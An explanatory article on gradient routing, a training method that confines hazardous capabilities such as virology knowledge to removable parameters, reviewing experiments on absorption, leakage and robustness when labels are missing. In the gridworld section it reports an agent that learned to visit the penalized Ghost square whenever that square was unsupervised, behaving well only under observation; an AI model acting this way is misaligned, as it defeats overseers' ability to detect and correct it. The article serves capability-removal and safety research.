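# Absorption in gradient routing: how unlabeled capabilities gather in the routed part of a network

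## What is gradient routing, and what is absorption?

Gradient routing is a way of training a neural network so that each piece of training data can change only a chosen part of the network. Its best-studied use is removing a capability. For instance, a developer who wants a language model without expert knowledge of virology lets the virology texts update only a small block of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network) and deletes that block after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and reported a useful side effect, which they named absorption. Routing only some of the data on a capability also seemed to make the network store what it learned from related, unrouted data in the same block.

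Forget data are data on the capability that the developer wants to remove, and retain data are all other data. The routed parameters are those in the block set aside for forget data, and the retained parameters are those in the rest of the network. Ablation means deleting the routed parameters or setting them to zero.

### Why not filter the data?

Gradient routing requires a person or classifier to label the forget data. A developer who has those labels could use a simpler method, data filtering, which leaves the labeled data out of training. Cloud and colleagues raise this objection, and their answer concerns cases where the labels are incomplete. Any forget data the filter misses goes into training as ordinary text, and the whole network learns from it.

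Real filters miss some harmful material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that training datasets are so large that developers tend to use keyword lists and lightweight classifiers, and that harmful passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. They cite a classifier for hazardous biology with 98 percent recall and only 44 percent precision, which means it misses 2 percent of the hazardous material and more than half of what it flags is harmless. Filtering with it removes over 8 percent of the training data. Larger models learn more from each example, so the missed material may matter more as models grow.

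Better labels would not solve everything either. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology contains much of the knowledge needed to make a bioweapon. A filter broad enough to exclude all of that knowledge would leave the model useless at biology.

Gradient routing lets the model train on all the data. Turner (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, a short talk on the paper, described the strategy toward an unwanted capability: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." If absorption occurs, part of what the model learns from undiscovered forget data (those without labels) is also stored in the routed parameters, so ablating them removes it along with the rest.

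### Masking gradients

In each of many training steps, the network makes a prediction (the forward pass), and a loss function turns the prediction's error into a single number, the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to shift each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The backward pass multiplies derivatives along the network's connections, from the loss toward the input, so blocking a connection also blocks any learning that depends on the gradient passing through it.

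Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and puts a weight on each connection in the backward pass. For a data point $z_i$ and a node $v$ in the network, Cloud and colleagues replace the usual derivative of the loss $L$ with a routed one:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{child}(v)}\alpha^i_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

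The nodes $u$ take the output of $v$ as an input, and $\alpha^i_{(v,u)}$ is the weight the developer chose for that connection on that data point. With every weight at 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient through the connection, and a fraction weakens it. A negative weight reverses the update, so the parameters behind it move toward a worse prediction. Some of the 2024 language-model runs used negative weights on the retained part. Setting a separate weight for every connection and data point would take far too much memory, so developers usually sort the data into a few groups, such as forget and retain, and mask a few layers.

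In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, the rule takes one line per layer:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but cuts them off from the backward pass. The two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask is, so the prediction does not change. Only the first term carries a gradient, which is multiplied by the mask. Suppose a layer has ten outputs and the last two belong to the routed block. For a labeled forget example, the mask is 0 on the first eight and 1 on the last two. For all other data, it is 1 on all ten.

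This line masks activations, the intermediate values that a layer outputs. In a block with two weight matrices, the first computes hidden values and the second turns them into the block's output. A zero mask on a hidden value stops the first matrix's weights for that value from updating, as intended. It also stops the signal from travelling further back through that value, so earlier layers update as though the value had no effect on the output. Forget data can still update the second matrix, because the backward pass reaches that matrix before it reaches the mask.

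The alternative is to mask parameter gradients by running the full backward pass, then setting the retained parameters' gradients to zero just before the optimizer updates the parameters. This amounts to giving each parameter its own learning rate for each data point, and it leaves the gradients of all other parameters unchanged. In *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda, members of the original team prefer this version because it damages performance less and so permits routing in more layers. Shilov and colleagues, who built their Selective Gradient Masking method on parameter masking, add the point about the second matrix. The 2024 experiments all masked activations, so some of the performance loss they report may come from that choice and not from routing in general.

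### The three-step hypothesis

Cloud and colleagues observed that localization extended beyond the labeled data. This happened when the routed data were a random sample of the forget data, and also when they were much narrower in meaning than the capability. For example, routing the single token "California" drew other states' names toward the same place in the network.

Their explanation has three steps. Training on the routed data creates features, meaning internal units of computation, that are useful for a broader task than the routed data cover. The network also uses these features on related, unrouted data, which reduces its error there. Because the error is smaller, the network does not learn the same features in its other parts.

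Suppose the routed texts are about influenza, and the routed parameters come to hold a feature that responds to viruses in general. When the network then trains on an unlabeled paper about herpes, that feature helps predict some of the vocabulary. This reduces the error on the paper, and so reduces the pressure to build a second virus feature in the retained parameters. Cloud and colleagues add that absorption "may also amplify the features causing it". Unlabeled data update all parameters, including the routed ones, so the herpes paper can strengthen the original virus feature.

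Absorption can happen only if the routed parameters are active while the network processes unrouted data. DEMix, an older modular design, gives each domain of text its own expert sub-network and runs only one expert per layer at a time. A feature in one expert cannot lower the error on text that another expert handles, so the other expert has to learn it again. *Selective modularity* describes the same problem with gates that switch a module on and off. If the gate turns off the module for harmful data while the model trains on that data, the rest of the network learns to predict it without the module.

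*Selective modularity* uses "absorption" for both an observed effect and an explanation of it, so the two are easy to confuse. In one place the word means the localizing effect, and in another it means that an existing feature prevents an update from creating a second version of that feature. The effect could be real even if this explanation were wrong.

Cloud and colleagues considered another explanation for why loss on forget data rises after ablation, which they call an internal "tug of war". The retained parameters learn to push the routed words' probabilities down while the routed parameters push them up. Ablation would then remove the upward push, and the model would predict those words badly without having lost the wider capability. A tug of war should hurt the routed tokens most. In preliminary measurements, however, the routed model had higher loss on unrouted forget tokens and lower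 loss on routed ones than a model trained only on retain data. This is some evidence against a tug of war, though general damage from ablation could also raise the loss on unrouted tokens. They left the learning dynamics as an open question, and the 2025 agenda still described the dynamics of absorption as "not well understood". Its open questions included whether absorbing features reinforce themselves, how the effect depends on the share of labeled data, and whether absorption picks up the same features across training runs.

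### A toy example

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, illustrates how the three steps could happen, though it doesn't come from any of these papers. Its output is $a + b$, and its target is 1. Parameter $a$ is routed and $b$ is retained. Half of the data are labeled and update only $a$, while the unlabeled half updates both.

The error is $e = 1 - a - b$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$. The gradient is $-e$ for each parameter, so an example that may update both raises each at rate $e$. Every example updates $a$, but only half of them update $b$, so averaged over the data, $a$ rises at rate $e$ and $b$ at rate $e/2$. Both start at zero, so $a$ stays twice as large as $b$, and both stop rising when their sum reaches 1, at $a = 2/3$ and $b = 1/3$. Ablation sets $a$ to zero, which lowers the prediction from 1 to 1/3.

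Without routing, both parameters rise at the same rate and end at 1/2. Deleting $a$ would then leave 1/2, which is the fair baseline for measuring what routing adds. Filtering does worse than training with or without routing, because it discards the labeled half of the data, but the unlabeled half still drives $a + b$ to 1, and the developer has set nothing aside to delete. Separate forward passes in the style of DEMix also fail. If labeled data ran through $a$ alone and unlabeled data through $b$ alone, $a$ could not reduce the error that trains $b$, so $b$ would also reach 1.

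In this first version, $b$ stops short only because $a$ has already removed part of their shared error. Each unlabeled example still moves $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, so there is no amplification.

Amplification appears once growth depends on size. Let each part be a product of two equal weights, $a = u \cdot u$ and $b = w \cdot w$, and let both parts start at 0.01. The gradient for $u$ is now $-2ue$, so $u$ rises at rate $2ue$ and $a$ rises at $2u \cdot 2ue = 4ae$. Only half of the data update $w$, so $b$ rises at $2be$. The logarithm of $a$ grows twice as fast as the logarithm of $b$, which means that

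$$\frac{a}{0.01} = \left(\frac{b}{0.01}\right)^2, \quad\text{or}\quad a = 100\,b^2.$$

Setting $a + b = 1$ gives $100b^2 + b - 1 = 0$, so $b \approx 0.095$ and $a \approx 0.905$. Without routing, each part still ends at 1/2. Each unlabeled example now moves the two parts in proportion to their size, and over the whole run about 84 percent of the growth from unlabeled data goes into $a$, although no mask directs it there. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) later gave these two effects separate names in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They called the smaller error "inoculation" and kept "absorption" for the smaller share of each update that reaches the retained parameters.

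The result depends heavily on how much of the data is labeled. The table gives the value of $b$, the only part of the prediction left after ablation.

| Share of data labeled | Plain sum, starting at 0 | Products, starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.095 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.016 |

With a tenth of the data labeled, the plain sum barely improves on the unrouted 1/2.

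Theoretical work also studies the product form. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) defines a diagonal linear network as a linear model in which every coefficient is a product of several weights. *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) recounts that small starting weights favor sparse solutions in such models, meaning solutions with few large coefficients. Starting size matters in the toy model too. If both parts begin at 0.0001, $b$ ends near 0.01. But sparsity alone does not produce the split, since the unrouted version starts equally small and still divides evenly. The split occurs because routing makes $a$ grow faster and the product form magnifies its lead.

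The toy model shows how absorption could arise, but not that it does in real networks. It has only one thing to learn, labeled and unlabeled examples teach the same thing, and there are no retain data. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Ward and colleagues had to modify Adam because it would have cancelled the differences in gradient scale that their routing created. In the toy model, with labeled and unlabeled examples mixed evenly in every batch, standard Adam would eliminate the lead of $a$, and both versions would end at half and half. Real networks are less exposed to this problem because their retained parameters also learn from retain data. Routing therefore changes the direction of the updates as well as their size, and rescaling does not undo the change in direction.

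## What did the 2024 experiments find?

Cloud and colleagues based the claim of absorption on four experiments. Three used language models with up to 0.7 billion parameters, and one used an agent that moved around a small grid. In all four, the team routed only part of the relevant data and then checked whether the effect extended beyond that part.

The labels were incomplete in two ways. In an experiment on children's stories, the team labeled a random sample of the forget data, so the unlabeled stories were just like the labeled ones. A filter that misses some documents by chance leaves similar gaps. In the other experiments, the labeled data were narrower than the capability: a single state name, twenty virology tokens, or only the episodes in which the agent could see that it was supervised. A filter leaves gaps like these when it detects some types of harmful text but misses others entirely.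 Narrow labels are a harder test because what the network learns from the labeled data has to carry over to data that look different.

Most of the results are changes in loss. Forget loss is the model's prediction error on forget data, and retain loss is its error on retain data. Removal should raise the forget loss and leave the retain loss unchanged. For a language model, a rise of 0.1 in loss means the probability it gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) typically falls by about 10 percent.

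### Forest stories with random gaps

The team trained a model with 28 million parameters on 400,000 simple stories that another language model had written. The forget data consisted of every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about a fifth of the total.

The researchers called their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. They first added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers of an eight-layer model. During training, they routed the distinctive words of labeled forest stories to these new neurons. They then deleted the neurons and repaired the damage by training on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two steps.

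The masks differed from word to word. Training on a word that is common everywhere, such as "the", updated the whole network. Training on "tree", which occurs only in forest stories, updated the new neurons normally but gave the original neurons in those layers a weight of −0.75, which reversed their updates. For "bird", which is about four times as common in forest stories as elsewhere, the original neurons got a weight in between.

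With every forest story labeled, the final forget loss was 1.91, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model. The retain loss was also higher, at 1.67 compared with 1.59, but this difference became negligible when forest stories made up only 5 percent of the data. The team also trained a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting those neurons changed almost nothing, so the rise in forget loss came from the routing.

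Many unlearning methods only hide a capability, and a little further training brings it back. To test for this, the team briefly retrained each model on forest stories. Representation misdirection for unlearning, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to the data it should forget, lost its effect within one batch. The ablated model was almost as hard to retrain as a model that had never seen a forest story.

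Data filtering was still the more robust method when labels were complete. One likely reason is that the masks covered only the neurons in five layers. Labeled forest stories updated the last three layers as usual, along with the attention blocks, which move information between words.

The order changed once labels were missing. The team labeled a random share of the forest stories and treated the rest as retain data. At every incomplete share they tried, Cloud and colleagues found that routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining on 64 forest stories. A forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives approximate readings of the curves. With half the forest stories labeled, forget loss rose by about 0.5 under routing and 0.3 under filtering. With a quarter labeled, it rose by about 0.25 and 0.15. (The team ran this experiment more than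 once with different settings, so these figures do not line up exactly with the losses above.)

Routing's advantage over filtering could be small after retraining. In one set of runs with 60 percent of the forest stories labeled, the retrained forget loss was 1.53 for routing and 1.49 for filtering, each plus or minus 0.02.

Even a small advantage seems odd at first. Both models trained on the same unlabeled forest stories, and the routed model also trained on the labeled ones, yet it ended up predicting forest stories worse. Absorption would explain this, since deleting the routed neurons would also remove some of what the model learned from the unlabeled stories. The negative mask weights could also explain part of it, because they trained the original neurons to mispredict forest words, and the filtered model had no such training. Brief retraining should undo much of that suppression,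 so the smaller advantage measured after retraining is more informative about absorption.

General damage is a third possibility, and the paper's sample texts show signs of it. The team gave several models an opening about a big oak tree. A filtered model continued fluently but turned the tree into a character named Bob who goes to a store for thread, as a model might if it had never learned what a tree is. The routed model wrote broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy." It also made mistakes when continuing an opening about a kind girl named Lily, which was unrelated to forests.

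Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that the method needed careful tuning and still worsened retain loss, which they thought "hints at a flaw in our application of the method". A commenter on the forum post objected that developers who care most about performance would therefore prefer filtering. This 2024 variant did worse than newer ones in later comparisons, which supports the concern about tuning.

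### Why DEMix did not help

The same experiment included a version of DEMix, the modular design that runs one expert per layer. Each layer had a retain expert and a forget expert. The forget experts processed the labeled forest stories, and the retain experts processed everything else. After training, the team deleted the forget experts.

With incomplete labels, this method did worse than Expand, Route, Ablate. Unlabeled forest stories run only through the retain experts, so those experts have to learn about trees on their own. Because they train on exactly the stories a filtered model would see, there is little reason to expect them to be worse than a filtered model at predicting forest stories.

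The contrast matters for the second step of the three-step hypothesis, in which existing features help to predict unlabeled data. DEMix also stores what it learns from labeled data separately, but it prevents those features from helping elsewhere, and the advantage over filtering disappears. This is the 2024 paper's best evidence for the mechanism. It is not a clean test, though, because DEMix also used no negative weights, sorted whole stories instead of words, and replaced the neurons in every layer. A cleaner test would leave Expand, Route, Ablate unchanged except for switching off the new neurons while the model trains on unlabeled stories.

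Anthropic later drew on both designs for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, a method that approximates several filtered models with one training run.

### One routed word: "California"

In the experiment with the narrowest labels, the team trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. They routed only one token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to as the model processes a token. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient through all the other entries in layers 6 to 18. They left the gradients for all other tokens unchanged.

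They then checked which tokens the model had come to associate with that entry. A language model stores an output vector $U_i$ for each token $i$, and it scores the token by comparing this vector with the final residual stream. The team ranked all tokens by

$$\frac{U_{i,0}}{\lVert U_i\rVert},$$

which measures how closely a token's vector lines up with the routed entry, here numbered 0. "California" came first, pointing in the negative direction. After its variants came Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which the team had routed.

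Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and "almonds" appear further down the top 300, but so do Kenya, "timeout" and "villain". The published list gives only the order, so it doesn't show how quickly the association weakens.

The entry also influenced what the model wrote. When the team subtracted 30 from the entry after layer 10, four of the five texts they sampled, including one on the wine industry, turned to California or other states. The fifth was about the nervous system.

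This is good evidence that routing one word can attract related words to the same place. It is weaker evidence for the third step of the hypothesis, in which the network does not learn the same features elsewhere. The team did not delete the entry and test what the model could still predict about Oregon, and they did not compare the ranking with that of an unrouted model. Related words tend to have similar output vectors in any language model, so moving the vector for "California" toward one entry would probably move the vectors for related words too. The other entries could still contain enough information to predict those words.

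### Twenty routed virology tokens

The largest experiment came closest to the intended use. The team trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus roughly half of the virology texts in WMDP-bio, a dataset for testing the removal of hazardous biology knowledge. They routed 20 tokens, among them "virus", "influenza", "vaccine", "DNA" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The rest of the virology text updated the whole network.

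After training, the researchers deleted the 640 neurons and repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general web text. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two virology samples to see how easily the knowledge came back, and recorded the lowest loss it reached.

| Text | Loss before ablation | Rise after ablation | Rise after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | +1.687 | +0.182 |
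| Virology, leaving out the routed tokens | 2.567 | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | 2.925 | +1.939 | +0.032 |

At the end, the typical probability of the correct token was about 17 percent lower on virology text and 3 percent lower on general text. Cloud and colleagues took the larger drop on virology text as evidence that routing had localized virology and ablation had removed it.

Nearly all of the rise in loss remained when the team left the routed tokens out of the measurement (middle row). This is their answer to the "tug of war" worry that ablation merely lowers the probability of the routed tokens. Taking probability away from "virus" leaves more for other words, so that alone would, if anything, lower the loss on them.

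The effect was therefore broader than 20 words, but it is much less clear whether it was specific to virology. Right after ablation, performance on general text had been harmed more than performance on virology text, and the selectivity appeared only after the repair. The repair used about 4.2 million tokens of general text, while the virology retraining used the same two samples repeatedly. General text might have recovered further for this reason alone, regardless of what the deleted neurons had stored.

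A control run could have settled the matter by deleting the same number of neurons from an ordinary model, repairing it in the same way and comparing the two gaps. The team reports no such run for virology, although it did one for the forest stories. It also did not train a filtered model for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how close routing came to full removal.

The team later ran a fairer version of the test, retraining the ablated model on its original data mix, which included some virology. Loss on general text recovered almost completely, but virology loss stayed about 0.1 above its starting value. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because rare material might recover more slowly after any kind of damage.

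### An agent under partial supervision

The gridworld experiment applied routing to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid until it reaches one of two squares, Diamond or Ghost. The developer wants it to reach Diamond but can tell which square it reached only if that square is under supervision, which the environment decides at random. Otherwise, the developer learns only that the agent reached one of the two.

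The agent can see which squares are under supervision. This makes the labels narrow, because the agent can learn to behave well only when it is supervised. An ordinary agent, penalized for every observed visit to Ghost, learned to go there whenever Ghost was closer and unsupervised.

The routed agent earned the same reward for either square. Its network began with two experts and a gate that set how much each contributed. When the developer could identify the square, only the matching expert received the gradient, and an extra loss term trained the gate to favor that expert. All other episodes updated both experts and the gate. For testing, the team fixed the gate so that only the Diamond expert was active, which amounts to ablating the Ghost expert.

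With 4 percent supervision, this agent reached Diamond in 70 percent of the hardest cases, where Ghost was closer and unsupervised. That was comparable to a baseline trained on a random 20 percent of episodes with every square identified, which is five times as much labeled data. The team reports that the agent remained steerable with as little as 1 percent supervision.

The routed agent's advantage was mainly speed. At 10 percent supervision, a baseline trained on randomly chosen, fully labeled episodes needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent's early performance. Given enough steps, the baseline's average return exceeded the routed agent's by about 0.2, where reaching Diamond is worth 1. The routed agent had never learned to avoid Ghost, so it walked onto the Ghost square if that square lay on the shortest path to Diamond.

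The gate complicates any conclusion about absorption. When the team tested routing without it, mixing the two experts equally at all times, the experts began to specialize early in training, but on average the specialization faded. If absorption reinforced itself here, the early difference should have grown. A gate without routing did not reliably separate the experts either, so the result depended on using both. The gate may have learned from labeled episodes which expert to use and then applied that to unlabeled ones. This would be useful generalization from few labels, but it differs from absorption, in which a shared feature reduces the error that trains the rest of the network.

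### When retain data teach the same features

The paper also includes an experiment on images of handwritten digits, in which a model compressed each image into 32 numbers and then reconstructed it. The experiment shows a limit on what routing or filtering can remove, though it doesn't test absorption, because the team labeled every image. When the team trained an ordinary version of the model only on the digits 5 to 9, a new decoder could still reconstruct 0 to 4 from the 32 numbers, with the same error of 0.08, because the two sets of digits are made up of the same strokes.

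Cloud and colleagues separated the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 by combining routing with a penalty on large values. A decoder that used only the half assigned to 5 to 9 had an error of 0.08 on those digits and 0.32 on 0 to 4. Much of this effect came from the penalty, since filtering with a penalty also separated the digits clearly, though less. If retain data alone can teach the features that a forbidden task needs, the retained parameters may learn them even when all the forget data is labeled. Cloud and colleagues call capabilities that depend on such features "entangled".

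## How well does capability removal survive missing labels?

In the forest-story experiment, routing removed more of the capability than filtering did whenever labels were missing. But routing also hurt the model's general performance, and its advantage over filtering was sometimes tiny after retraining. Shilov and colleagues changed the masks to reduce the harm to general performance, and they measured the effect of missing labels much more closely than the 2024 team had.

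### Selective Gradient Masking

The method sets aside a small part of every layer for forget data. In the main experiments, this part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden neurons. How the network handles a text in training depends on how sure the developer is about the text's label.

| Data | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
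| Labeled forget data | All | Routed only |
| Unlabeled data | All | All |
| Confident retain data | Retained only | Retained only |

Confident retain data are texts that the classifier confidently judges harmless. Switching off the routed parameters for these texts trains the rest of the network to work without those parameters, so ablation does less damage. The 2024 language-model runs instead repaired the damage afterwards. However, any forget data placed in the confident group by mistake will train the retained parameters while the routed ones are off, so texts the classifier is unsure about belong in the unlabeled group. DEMix had this problem with all of its unlabeled forget data.

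The masks apply to parameter gradients, which is less disruptive than masking activations and lets through less of the forget data. They also cover every layer, whereas in the 2024 runs forget data could update several layers.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The team trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation. They aimed to remove the model's Spanish capability. They hid a random share of the Spanish stories among the unlabeled data and compared their method with filtering and with a 2024-style version that masked activations.

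Before measuring the losses, they calibrated every model by training one extra number per vocabulary token, which raises or lowers that token's probability in every context. This step would reveal whether an ablated model still knew Spanish but gave all Spanish words too little probability.

With filtering, forget loss dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. It dropped more slowly with both kinds of routing, and Selective Gradient Masking had the highest forget loss of the three methods at every level of incomplete labeling. Its retain loss was lower than that of the 2024-style version throughout, but higher than filtering's.

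With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, the routed model's forget loss (its loss on Spanish) almost equaled that of a model trained on no Spanish. But it predicted English only as well as the filtered model had 80 percent of the way through training. Being worse at prediction in general could also raise its forget loss, so the team compared routing and filtering at equal retain loss (loss on English) and found that routing still had the higher forget loss.

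### Leakage

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This showed how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given forget loss. Leakage is the amount needed to match the routed model's forget loss, divided by the amount of undiscovered Spanish in the routed model's training data.

In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish was undiscovered, which came to 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

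$$\text{leakage}=\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0067$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. With gradient routing, the 64-million-parameter model's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as the undiscovered share rose to 40 percent.

Leakage compares amounts of data, so a leakage of 0.0067 doesn't mean that the model kept only 0.67 percent of what it could have learned. A model learns much more from its first million tokens of Spanish than from its hundredth million. Multiplying leakage by the undiscovered share gives a number that is easier to interpret, the miss rate of an equally effective filter. In the example, 0.0067 times 20 percent is about 0.13 percent, so a filter would have to catch about 99.87 percent of the Spanish to do as well.

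The team measured leakage without the calibration step. Some of the apparent removal could therefore be the shallow kind that calibration corrects, in which case the true leakage is higher.

Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the number of routed neurons stayed fixed and their share of each layer's hidden neurons shrank from an eighth to a thirty-second. This is encouraging for larger models, but all of these models are tiny by current standards, and the amount of training data grew with model size.

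### When the classifier flags harmless text

A classifier can also mistake harmless text for forget data. These false positives reduce the useful training data under both methods, because filtering discards the text and routing lets it update only parameters that the developer will delete. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the bilingual task.

Routing generally removed more of the Spanish capability than filtering did unless the classifier caught all the Spanish, and the difference was largest when it caught between 40 and 80 percent. Routing also had a higher retain loss over most of the range, and this gap was widest when the classifier was accurate. A developer with a nearly perfect classifier therefore has little reason to prefer routing. In practice, though, classifiers usually reach high recall by flagging a lot of harmless text, as the hazardous-biology classifier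 with 44 percent precision did.

The confident retain data were always a true sample of the English stories, so these runs don't show what happens when that group includes some forget data.

### Biology in Wikipedia

The bilingual task is easy because the missing labels are random and Spanish looks different from English in almost every word. In a larger, more realistic experiment, the team trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. An automatic classifier gave each article a single topic, and the articles it labeled as biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens.

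The researchers added no artificial errors to the labels. They expected articles on medicine or chemistry to contain some biology, which would go into training unlabeled. They used a random tenth of the non-biology articles as confident retain data, so some unlabeled biology probably ended up there too. Nobody knows how much biology the labels missed, so leakage can't be calculated.

The experiment compared routing with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, the table reports each one as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would reach the same loss.

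| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (lower means stronger removal) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| General topics | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

Routing clearly did better than the strict filter, removing more biology and keeping nearly twice as much of the neighboring subjects, measured in compute. The choice between routing and the weak filter is less obvious. Both removed nearly all the biology by this measure, and the weak filter did far less damage to medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might look practical on these numbers, but argue that larger models could learn dangerous material from the few examples a filter misses, and that this would not show up in a small model's loss.

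On general topics, routing was equivalent to losing about 5 percent of the training compute relative to an unfiltered model (the paper also gives 6 percent). The gap between routing and the weak filter is closer to 14 percent, because the filtered models used the compute saved on biology to train on extra general text and so scored above the unfiltered baseline of 1.

The higher biology loss was spread over many words rather than concentrated in a few extreme failures. The team found a similar pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead.

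### How quickly the biology comes back

The team then retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. Each retraining step contained 260,000 biology tokens.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, which had lost its effect within one batch on the forest stories, lasted 50 steps of retraining. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps to retrain. The routed model and the strictly filtered model, which had never seen an article labeled as biology, both took 350, so they were equally hard to retrain by this test.

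The routed model was also slightly worse at general topics, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss was about the same as the routed model's. The routed model now took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first and then followed the same curve, which suggests that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. The small lead over weak filtering in the original test may therefore have come from general degradation, but the large lead over the unlearning method is much harder to explain that way.

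These results also depend on the details of the masks. When the team ran the 2024-style version on Wikipedia, its trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge only matched the weak filter's. It also trained much less efficiently, ending with losses that the weakly filtered model had reached after about 20 percent of its training. This version used zero masks instead of the negative masks from the forest-story runs, so it may not show the 2024 method at its best.

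The team also tried loosening the new masks by letting biology articles update the output matrices of each block. This made the model better at other topics, but its overall trade-off was worse than that of either filter. Some forms of gradient routing tolerate missing labels much better than others.

### Half the labels missing in four domains

Selective Gradient Masking produced a good model without biology, but its full model was weak at biology. The main Wikipedia model had a compute ratio of only 0.15 on biology even before ablation. This matters to a developer who wants to give vetted virologists the full model and everyone else the ablated one.

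Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) for this purpose. Each layer has a small module for every restricted domain, alongside a large core that is always active. Labeled text from a domain runs through the core and that domain's module. It always updates the module, but in the main experiments it updated the core only half the time. Unlabeled text runs through and updates the core and all the modules.

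The restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialized code. Together they made up about 1 percent of the training data. Roland and colleagues also reported compute ratios, which they calculated from the learning curve of one ordinary model trained on all the data:

$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{s(\ell)}{s(\ell_0)}$$

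Here $\ell$ is the tested model's loss, $\ell_0$ is the ordinary model's final loss, and $s$ is the training step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training. Shilov and colleagues derived their ratios from models of several sizes, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

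With full labels, GRAM had no advantage in removal. At 800 million parameters, the average ratio on forget data was 0.54 for GRAM, 0.53 for filtering and 0.51 for low-rank finetuning. Low-rank finetuning trains a filtered model, then adds each restricted domain back through a small, removable set of weights.

To test missing labels, Roland and colleagues used models with 400 million parameters and removed the labels from half of all the data. Filtering and low-rank finetuning treated the unlabeled half as general text. The table shows the forget ratios they report at this size, before and after an attacker finetunes the model on about half a million tokens from each forbidden domain.

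| Method | Full labels | Full labels, after finetuning | Half labels | Half labels, after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Data filtering | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Low-rank finetuning | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Filtering lost most of its effect when half the labels were missing, but GRAM lost much less. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99 for the other two methods.

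The full-label and half-label columns come from slightly different set-ups. The fully labeled models kept virology, so their figures are averages over the other three domains, while the half-labeled models had all four removed. Roland and colleagues also had to shrink GRAM's modules to get good results with half the labels. Comparisons between methods within a column are therefore more reliable than the exact change between columns.

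Finetuning narrowed GRAM's lead over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09, but this doesn't necessarily mean that much of GRAM's removal was shallow. The fully labeled filtered model, which had never trained on the forbidden domains, also rose by 0.16 under finetuning. Any model without a capability can learn some of it from half a million tokens. The half-labeled filtered model did not improve because it had already learned from far more data than the attacker supplied.

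The team also trained GRAM at seven sizes up to 5 billion parameters. Its forget ratio fell from 0.70 at the smallest size to 0.42 at the largest, close to filtering's at every size. All of those runs had full labels, so they don't test how well routing works when labels are missing. The half-labeled runs tested only one share of missing labels, chosen at random. Roland and colleagues list non-random labeling errors as a question for future work. A classifier that consistently misses one branch of virology would make such errors, and the Wikipedia experiment is the closest test of them here.

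### Redirecting corrupted data after training

Gradient routing needs at least some labels during training. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) applies a related approach to models that have already been trained. The models are image classifiers whose training data included corrupted examples, only some of which the developer later discovers.

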